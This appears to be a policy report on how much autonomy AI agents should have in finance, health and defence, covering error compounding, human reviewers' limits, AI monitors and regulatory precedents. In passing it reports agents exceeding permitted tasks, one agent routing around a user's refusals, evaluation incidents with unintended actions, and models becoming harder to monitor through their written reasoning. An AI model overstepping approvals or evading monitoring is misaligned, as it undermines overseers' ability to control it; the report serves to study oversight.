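An agent can be right at almost every step and still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and all *n* steps must go right, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time.

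| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Neither assumption is quite true, and both usually make the estimate too pessimistic. If the agent repairs half of its own mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and it finishes 78% of the 50-step tasks. If errors cluster in a few hard tasks, as Sol's did, the agent is more likely to complete the other tasks without error than the formula predicts.

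The formula still helps to explain how a capable agent can score so badly. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task in the Stanford test. If every call had been equally likely to fail and the agent had repaired none of its mistakes, a success rate of 46% would mean it got about 98% of calls right.

Better models do not automatically solve this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Their reliability measures covered whether an agent gave the same result each time, coped with reworded requests and faulty tools, and could tell when it was likely to fail. They scored the harm from failures separately, because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a misleadingly good average score.

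Benchmarks may also miss rare misbehaviour. In several incidents during evaluations in 2026, agents took actions their operators had not intended, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### A model that checks clinicians in Kenya

Some of the best evidence from real care concerns a tool that only gives advice. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to an OpenAI model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it. The model reviews the clinician's work, which reverses the usual form of oversight.

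*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed some of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers work for Penda (which runs the tool), OpenAI (which sells the model) and the county government, so the most favourable result comes largely from people with an interest in it.

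A later randomised trial found no clear benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the tool, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes the possibility of no effect. Some of the researchers work for Penda, but none work for OpenAI.

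Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. Fewer mistakes in these records may not make many patients healthier within two weeks if treatment seldom fails. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

### When the advice is wrong

Penda's clinics also provide a rare measurement of how clinicians respond to harmful AI advice in practice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians used an earlier version of the tool that gave advice on request. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 of them. Clinicians fully adopted it in 25 of those cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48 (about 42%). Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

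The clinicians may have recognised less than 42% of the bad advice. They changed nothing in 62% of all the records, so they probably left some of the harmful advice unused without recognising that it was harmful. However, the physicians found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' original notes, but harmful AI advice in under 8%.

People can also reject good advice, so a reviewer who can overrule a machine may make the result worse as well as better. In the randomised trial, experts examined 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%.

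### What earlier studies found

Researchers doubted human oversight before generative agents existed. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people were largely unable to provide the oversight that the policies required, and that the policies therefore made faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safer. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight worked before they relied on it.

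*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
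|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the AI system and set it to err in 30% of the later cases, so the figures do not directly predict what happens with a real product.

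A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore helps most when they know something the agent does not, such as that a supplier has just gone out of business.

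A randomised trial from the same year fits this pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently did not use much of what it could offer.

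*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that a model's explanations of its answers do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The people who benefit most from a model's suggestions may therefore be the least able to check them.

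### Approving what an agent wants to do

Newer experiments test the kind of approval that agents request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents asked people for permission to do things that went beyond the agents' task. People who approved or refused actions one at a time approved 96 of 238 such requests, or 40%.

In the first randomised sample, participants who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason for organisations to test the approval triggers their staff choose before relying on them.

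People also approve more as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, and their approval rate rose over time. The median delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time the code spent waiting, so it does not show that they read more carefully. The study cannot show how much of the rise in approvals was due to carelessness, because the code may have improved or some reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

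Interviews and incident reports give reason to suspect that people sometimes approve agents' actions without checking them properly. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described working under pressures that make repeated approval as much a sign of habit, fatigue or a deadline as of trust. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another way of doing the job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of them the same cases, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. People mostly report failures, so these numbers do not measure how often approval works.

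*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect. This could help people catch errors they would miss when approving one step at a time. For example, a clerk may see nothing wrong with changing a supplier's bank details on Monday or paying that supplier on Tuesday, although together the two steps send the money to a fraudster.

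These experiments tested clinicians and software users, so a bank would still have to measure how many errors its own clerks catch.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can only catch mistakes they still know how to recognise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using the AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the drop.

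Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. In an experiment published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Anthropic sells such assistants, so the result goes against its commercial interest. The experiment was too short to show whether the gap would last, but a bank that gives all its routine cases to agents may find in ten years that nobody is qualified to review the difficult ones.

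### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day at a bank, 1% of them are wrong, and a person reviews each one before it takes effect. If the reviewers catch 60% of the 100 wrong actions, about the rate in the permission experiment, the other 40 take effect. At two minutes per review, the work takes about 333 hours a day, a full day's work for 44 people.

The number of errors that get through depends equally on the agent and the reviewers:

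| Share of actions that are wrong | Wrong actions a day | Left if reviewers catch 40% | Left if they catch 60% | Left if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and errs once in 1,000 makes 10 errors a day, all of which get through if there is no reviewer. If the agent errs once in 100, 10 errors a day still get through when reviewers catch 90% of them, and 40 when reviewers catch 60%. Improving the agent may therefore reduce uncaught errors more than adding reviewers would, if the bank can measure such a low error rate.

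The reviewers' workload does not fall as the agent improves, so each error they catch takes more work. The bank's reviewers work about five and a half hours per error caught when the agent's error rate is 1%, and about 56 hours when it is 0.1%. That much work may be worthwhile to catch an error that would wrongly pay out a customer's house deposit, but not to catch a duplicate refund for a kettle.

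Reviewers can also refuse correct actions by mistake. If they do this for 1% of correct actions, they block 99 good actions to stop 60 bad ones. Someone then has to sort out the wrongly blocked actions, and in a hospital the delay could hurt a patient.

The 60% is probably too high for such a job, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and the Kenyan clinicians in 8%. A clerk who has approved 99 correct payments since the last bad one has good reason to expect the next to be correct.

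A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by inserting known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Agreement rates are a poor substitute because they leave out mistakes that both the reviewers and the software missed. The doctors who checked Utah's prescription pilot agreed with most of the software's renewals, but they also worked for the company that runs it. The retinopathy trial is better evidence because an outside reading centre established the correct answers, although the device's maker paid for the study.

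### Whether AI monitors can replace reviewers

A second AI system can read all 10,000 actions without the boredom that affects human reviewers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. The monitor can block an action or refer it to a person.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor flags 80 of the 100 wrong actions and 2% of the correct ones. Staff then have 278 actions to review instead of 10,000:

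| Arrangement | Hours of human work a day | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything for two minutes and catch 60% | 333 | 40 |
| People review only flagged actions for two minutes and catch 60% | 9 | 52 |
| People review only flagged actions for ten minutes and catch 90% | 46 | 28 |

The third arrangement lets through fewer errors than reviewing every action, and takes about a seventh of the work. It also gives reviewers a better reason to pay attention, because nearly three in ten of the actions they see are wrong. But this result depends on the assumption that the monitor flags 80% of errors. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and flags only 30 of the 100 errors, 73 get through even with careful reviewers.

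No one can yet guarantee a figure like 80%. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of advanced models before their release. It finds that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

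An agent that plans a forbidden transfer in plain words is easy to catch, but only while it has to write out its reasoning and does not adjust what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic training lets models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. It concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor in this way. It calls its measures imperfect, but OpenAI sells the models and has little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

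This matters less for jobs where a monitor can check the action without seeing the agent's reasoning, such as comparing a refund with the order record. The reasoning is more useful when each action looks harmless by itself, or when there is no record to compare it with, as when an agent chooses between two treatments. In those cases, a monitor that becomes less reliable with each new model cannot simply replace a person, even though the person may be catching only half of the errors.

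## How much autonomy would these regimes tolerate?

Human reviewers miss many errors, and AI monitors may miss more as models improve, so some of an agent's actions will go wrong whoever checks them. Regulators have to decide where they can accept that risk. US regulators have already accepted it for automated trading, an eye test, insurance approvals and, in Utah, a few kinds of prescription.

### What the existing permissions have in common

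Seven conditions recur in these arrangements, but few of them hold every time.

| Condition | Automated trading | Eye screening | Utah prescribing | Insurance approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Partly: the software only sends orders, but may follow any lawful strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured performance | No: brokers review their controls, not the quality of the trades | Yes, in a trial with targets | Partly: doctors' agreement, not patients' health | Partly: California requires periodic reviews but sets no pass mark |
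| Capped loss | Yes | No | Partly: Doctronic can renew at most 90 days' supply | No, though the insurer pays |
| Reversible actions | Rarely | Mostly | Partly: a patient can stop a drug but may already have come to harm | Rarely |
| Logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A way to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A liable party | The broker | The maker, by contract | Unsettled for Doctronic; Nolla may not disclaim liability | The insurer |

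Logs and a way to stop the software are the only conditions that apply without qualification in every case. Actions can be reversed less often than one might expect. After Knight Capital's runaway orders in 2012, the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the other losses. A Medicare Advantage plan that approves a treatment in advance generally cannot later refuse to pay for it on medical grounds, unless the plan has good cause or evidence of fraud.

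Regulators seem to accept one safeguard in place of another. A broker's limits cap what a trading algorithm can lose, so the SEC does not ask whether the algorithm is any good. The FDA wanted a trial of the eye test first, but set no cap on the number of patients it could misjudge. The difference probably reflects who gets hurt. Regulators ask for limits when the main loss is money and falls on a firm that can pay, and for evidence when the loss falls on a patient.

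The conditions are also not enough. An insurer's software that refuses treatments does a narrow job, keeps logs, has an off switch and belongs to a company that patients can hold to account. Patients can appeal, so its refusals are more reversible than approvals. Yet California and Medicare both require a clinician for refusals, and the insurer's financial interest in refusing helps to explain why. Arguably, then, an eighth condition is that whoever runs the agent should be worse off when the agent makes mistakes.

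The Pentagon exempts a warship's defences for a different reason. Although a shot can't be undone, the crew could be killed while waiting for approval.

All these precedents are American, so they are weaker evidence of what European regulators would accept. But British variable recurring payments follow a similar pattern, with a narrow task and limits that the bank enforces.

### Which actions fall where

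In the tables below, "alone" means nobody approves the action beforehand, although the agent still has limits and someone is still accountable for what it does. "With triggers" means conditional autonomy. "A person" means a person must make or approve the decision. "Inference" marks a classification that no rule or precedent settles.

| Action in finance | Placing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a share order within the broker's limits | Alone | SEC Rule 15c3-5 |
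| Refuses a consumer loan | Alone in the US, and in the UK with ordinary data; in the EU only under an exception | US credit law, which requires reasons but not a person; UK data law; GDPR Article 22 |
| Refunds £60 for a kettle | Alone | Inference: no rule requires approval, and the shop can absorb the loss |
| Pays a supplier | With triggers | The FSB's voluntary guidance |
| Wires a customer's house deposit | A person | Inference: the money is hard to recover |
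| Sends a broker's marketing email to 500 retail customers | A person | FINRA Rule 2210 |

| Action in health | Placing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Books an appointment | Alone | Inference: the software is not a medical device, and the patient can rebook |
| Screens for diabetic retinopathy | Alone | FDA authorisation of a specific product |
| Approves coverage for a treatment | Alone | Medicare Advantage rules; inference under California's SB 1120 |
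| Adjusts insulin within a clinician's plan | With triggers | FDA clearance of UpDoc |
| Renews a routine prescription | With triggers in the later phases of Utah's pilot; generally a person elsewhere | Utah's waiver; licensing and prescription law |
| Refuses coverage on medical grounds | A person | SB 1120 and Medicare Advantage rules |
| Conducts therapy in Illinois | A person | The state's 2025 statute |

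| Action in defence | Placing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Orders truck parts from military stores | Alone, up to a limit | Inference: Directive 3000.09 does not apply |
| Shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed warship | Alone, while sailors monitor it | Directive 3000.09 |
| Searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them | With triggers, after the senior review | Directive 3000.09 |
| Recommends targets for air strikes | A person decides on each target | Inference: the directive is unclear |
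| Launches a nuclear weapon | A person | A policy statement in a 2024 defence act |

The law's strictness does not match the size of the possible harm. An American lender may let an agent refuse someone a mortgage on its own, but a broker may not let one send a marketing email to 500 people that way. The email rule dates from before generative AI, when firms sent few enough mass communications for a manager to read each one.

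The placing of the target list is the one people are most likely to dispute. A commander could argue, with support from the evidence on reviewers, that officers who approve hundreds of targets a day add little. Because the harm is permanent and the people harmed cannot appeal, the better answer is to give officers fewer targets and the means to check them.

An agent's access can matter more than its task. The FSB draft warns that an agent with a minor task may still have access to sensitive data or important systems, and could do serious damage if it goes beyond that task. The refund agent belongs in the "alone" row only if it can open the order being refunded but not the whole customer database.

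### How much the refund agent could lose

Suppose the shop has grown into a large retailer, whose agent can pay refunds of up to £100. On a normal day it pays about 20 an hour, averaging £60 each, but the software could pay 400 an hour. If something goes wrong, the most it can lose before someone halts it is:

*largest payment × payments per hour × hours until someone stops it*

With a two-hour delay, that is £100 × 400 × 2, or £80,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves the loss.

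| Change to the limits | Calculation | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100 × 400 × 2 | £80,000 |
| Lower the cap to £50 | £50 × 400 × 2 | £40,000 |
| Allow only 40 refunds an hour | £100 × 40 × 2 | £8,000 |
| Stop the agent within 15 minutes | £100 × 400 × 0.25 | £10,000 |
| Make all three changes | £50 × 40 × 0.25 | £500 |
| Allow at most £2,500 in any 60 minutes | £2,500 × 2 | £5,000 |
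| Leave the limits alone, with nobody looking from 11 p.m. on Saturday to 9 a.m. on Monday | £100 × 400 × 34 | £1,360,000 |

A £50 cap on each refund would send the £60 kettle refund, and probably most others, to a clerk. Limiting the agent to 40 refunds an hour would barely affect the shop, because that is twice the normal rate. Faster detection requires an alarm that works at night and a person or software to respond to it. The hourly limit on the total amount paid out is the most useful single change here because it applies whatever mix of payments the agent makes.

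These are worst cases, in which every payment is wrong, and they assume that the payment system enforces the limits.

A small, steady error can eventually cost more than a large, sudden one. If 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, the shop loses about £12 an hour, which may not trigger an alarm. Over a year it loses about £105,000, more than the £80,000 lost in the runaway. Rate limits don't catch these errors, so the shop also needs to check a sample of ordinary refunds.

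The same calculation applies to patients, counting people exposed instead of pounds lost. If an app issued 100 prescriptions a week and a doctor checked a sample once a week, a fault that affected every prescription could reach 100 patients before anyone noticed. Limiting the dose would reduce the harm to each patient, and checking daily would reduce the number exposed.

### Harms that a money cap misses

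A cap would not stop an agent from wrongly refusing refunds, because refusals don't count towards it. The shop even gains from these refusals, at least until customers complain or the Competition and Markets Authority investigates. A cap also would not stop an agent from disclosing customers' addresses, deleting files or treating one group of customers worse than another.

A cap at each firm also does little to limit the combined loss when many firms' agents fail together. If 200 shops used the same agent and an attacker found one hidden instruction that fooled it, the shops could lose £16 million in total while each stayed within its £80,000 cap.

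Financial markets have a more serious version of the problem. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank warned that more autonomous AI could amplify price swings and cash shortages. For example, 50 funds could cause a crash by all selling in the same minute, even if each sold an amount well within its own limits, and no fund could foresee this from its own logs.

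### The case for approving consequential acts

Some regulators and professionals would still require a person to approve the most important actions. Utah's medical licensing board took this view of prescription refills, and the FSB moved towards it in October when it called for approval triggers.

A reviewer who catches only 60% of dangerous orders still prevents more than half of the injuries, while a fine imposed afterwards prevents none of them. People may be able to keep up with the reviews, contrary to the usual objection, because consequential actions may be rare. If 50 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions are consequential and each needs 20 minutes, three people can review them. Reviewing all 10,000 for two minutes each would require 44 people and produce worse reviews.

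People can also approve the rules instead of each case. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank, cited in the FSB draft, whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The example shows that a bank can keep human approval without slowing its monitoring, but the figures don't show how much of the fall in losses came from the agent or what the analysts' checks added.

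The weak point is deciding which actions are consequential enough to need human approval. Steps that look harmless individually can do damage together, so approval triggers have to cover combinations of actions, and few firms know how to do that well.

### The case for accountability and system-level controls

Several senior financial officials doubt that human approval can work at scale. The executives at the Bank of England and the FSB whom Alexander cited in May 2026 put overall accountability first. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a European Central Bank forum in Portugal that having a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Seers (2026). Seers saw a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that its existing frameworks were enough. In the same speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) urged central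 banks to adapt quickly and strengthen the financial system's resilience.

At roundtables with the Bank of England, financial firms said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). Several participants also expected their usual method of validating models to become unsustainable. That method relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is much harder with a language model than with a credit-scoring model.

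The alternative is to make a firm and its executives answer for the whole process, and to build controls into the systems that agents use. Seers reports that the Bank is considering kill switches and "enhanced recovery" for banks' core systems. The kill switches could apply to trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has also called for a kill switch, Popowicz reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). American stock exchanges already have a similar control. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index triggers a pause in trading in all shares, whatever caused the fall.

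Payment systems could do a similar job. An agent usually needs a bank, a card network or another payment company to move money. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, describes this infrastructure as "reversible chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling agents. A payment network could, for instance, pause every payment from agents that use a compromised model, then let them resume after a fix. No single shop could do that, so chokepoints address the failure of 200 shops at once much better than individual caps do.

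Unlike a tired clerk, these controls work at the agent's speed, apply to every transaction and do not become complacent. They also place most of the responsibility on the people who design the system and can change it.

Industry wants much the same thing, with less emphasis on executives. Respondents to the FSB's draft ranged from the American Bankers Association to the AI Standards Lab (FSB, 2026). One of them, the trade body GFMA (2026), asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. For lower-risk uses, it prefers automated controls and alerts to manual reviews that add nothing. It wants supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works, and argues that approving an agent before launch is not enough because what the agent can do may change afterwards. Banks have an interest in this position because they would save money on reviewers, but the experiments on reviewers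 support much of it.

GFMA is less convincing on risks that cross firms. It argues that dependence on a few AI suppliers is a problem for the financial system, and that regulators should not leave individual firms to manage it. That is reasonable if someone else manages it, but nobody will until regulators build the controls.

Accountability also has to be clear enough to change what people do. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle sees an accountability gap for senior managers and thinks the FCA's examples of good practice reveal little about what it expects. A manager who does not know which steps the regulator considers reasonable may become another of Elish's crumple zones. The easiest way for that manager to protect themselves is to have a clerk approve the agent's actions again.

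The gap is wider in the United States, where the new guidance on bank models excludes agents. State attorneys general wrote to Congress in September to warn about AI's threat to the financial system. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies that excluded agents. The advocacy group Better Markets (2026) had asked for the exclusion to end, arguing that it lets banks "self-govern the highest-risk, least-understood systems". It also wants the law to settle who is liable before agents become entrenched. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) was more cautious, asking a House committee to monitor how consumer protection law applies to agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, treated the matter partly as a question of competitiveness, telling the Treasury that unclear rules stifle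 innovation as well as endangering firms and their customers (Warner, 2026).

None of these requests would require a person to approve each action. American critics mostly object that agents may soon act without a reviewer or clear rules on who pays.

Breeden's remark also concerned only human approval of *all* agent actions, so it leaves room for a person to confirm some of them, such as a house deposit. The Bank is cautious in its own use of AI too. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* includes a description of the Bank's approach as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human "somewhere in the loop".

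The argument is weakest outside finance. A bank can repay stolen money and a regulator can rescue a failing bank's customers, but no recovery plan can undo the death of a patient or of a family in a misidentified building.

### The case for autonomy that grows with performance

An agent's freedom could instead depend on its record. Hsu's gates for banks and the stages of Utah's pilots work this way. GFMA wants supervisors to support voluntary sandboxes and pilots, where firms can try an agent under controlled conditions before using it widely.

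The FSB draft suggests that firms define when an agent's performance should move it from one form of oversight to another. If an agent does badly, the firm could add human oversight or confine the agent to lower-risk work until the problem is solved. Some banks already "certify" agents for particular uses and record the limits in their inventories.

This approach gives firms a more direct reason to measure errors than the other two do. It also avoids giving a permanent answer to a question that changes with each generation of models. Otherwise, a regulator who required approval for every refund in 2026 might still require it in 2036 because nobody had said what evidence would be enough to end the requirement.

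Ruling out rare errors takes many cases. A perfect record over *n* cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of seeing no serious errors is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* if their true rate is *p*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. If reviewers notice only 60% of serious errors, this limit rises to about 5/*n*.

| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers notice every error | If they notice 60% |
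|---|---|---|
| 100 (the first phase of Nolla's pilot) | 3% | 5% |
| 250 (the first phase of Doctronic's) | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1,250 (both of Doctronic's fully reviewed phases) | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

Doctronic could therefore get a perfect score in its first phase even if it makes serious errors in one renewal out of 50 on average. That error rate may be tolerable for acne cream but not for a blood thinner. The refund agent is in a much better position. At 20 refunds an hour, it would handle 30,000 in about two months, and the shop could tolerate the mistakes while learning from them.

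The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A new model version can break that assumption, and so can an attacker who waits until the agent has earned a higher payment limit. In war, the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover. Firms would need to repeat their tests after each update and keep some limits on the agent however good its record is.

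It must also be possible to reduce an agent's autonomy. A hospital that dismisses its reviewers after a good year cannot easily restore human approval when a new version performs badly, and its remaining staff may have lost the skill to review the agent's work. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report lists this loss of skill among the risks of AI. Keeping some trained reviewers would reduce the savings expected from the agent, so firms will be tempted not to.

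### Singapore's mixture

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI combines parts of all these approaches. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and promotes the digital economy, launched it in January 2026. Unlike the financial regulator's guidelines, the framework covers every sector.

Under the framework, organisations should assess an agent's risks beforehand and limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should make people meaningfully accountable, including by setting checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as one that is irreversible or high-stakes. They should test agents, introduce them gradually and monitor them in use. They should also tell users what an agent can do and train them to work with it.

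For the refund agent, this would mean a payment cap, a named manager, a slow launch and a clerk's approval for unusual claims. The framework gives less guidance on difficult cases, because it leaves organisations to decide which actions have high stakes. It is also voluntary, so a clinic that followed every recommendation would still need a licensed person to prescribe wherever the law requires one.
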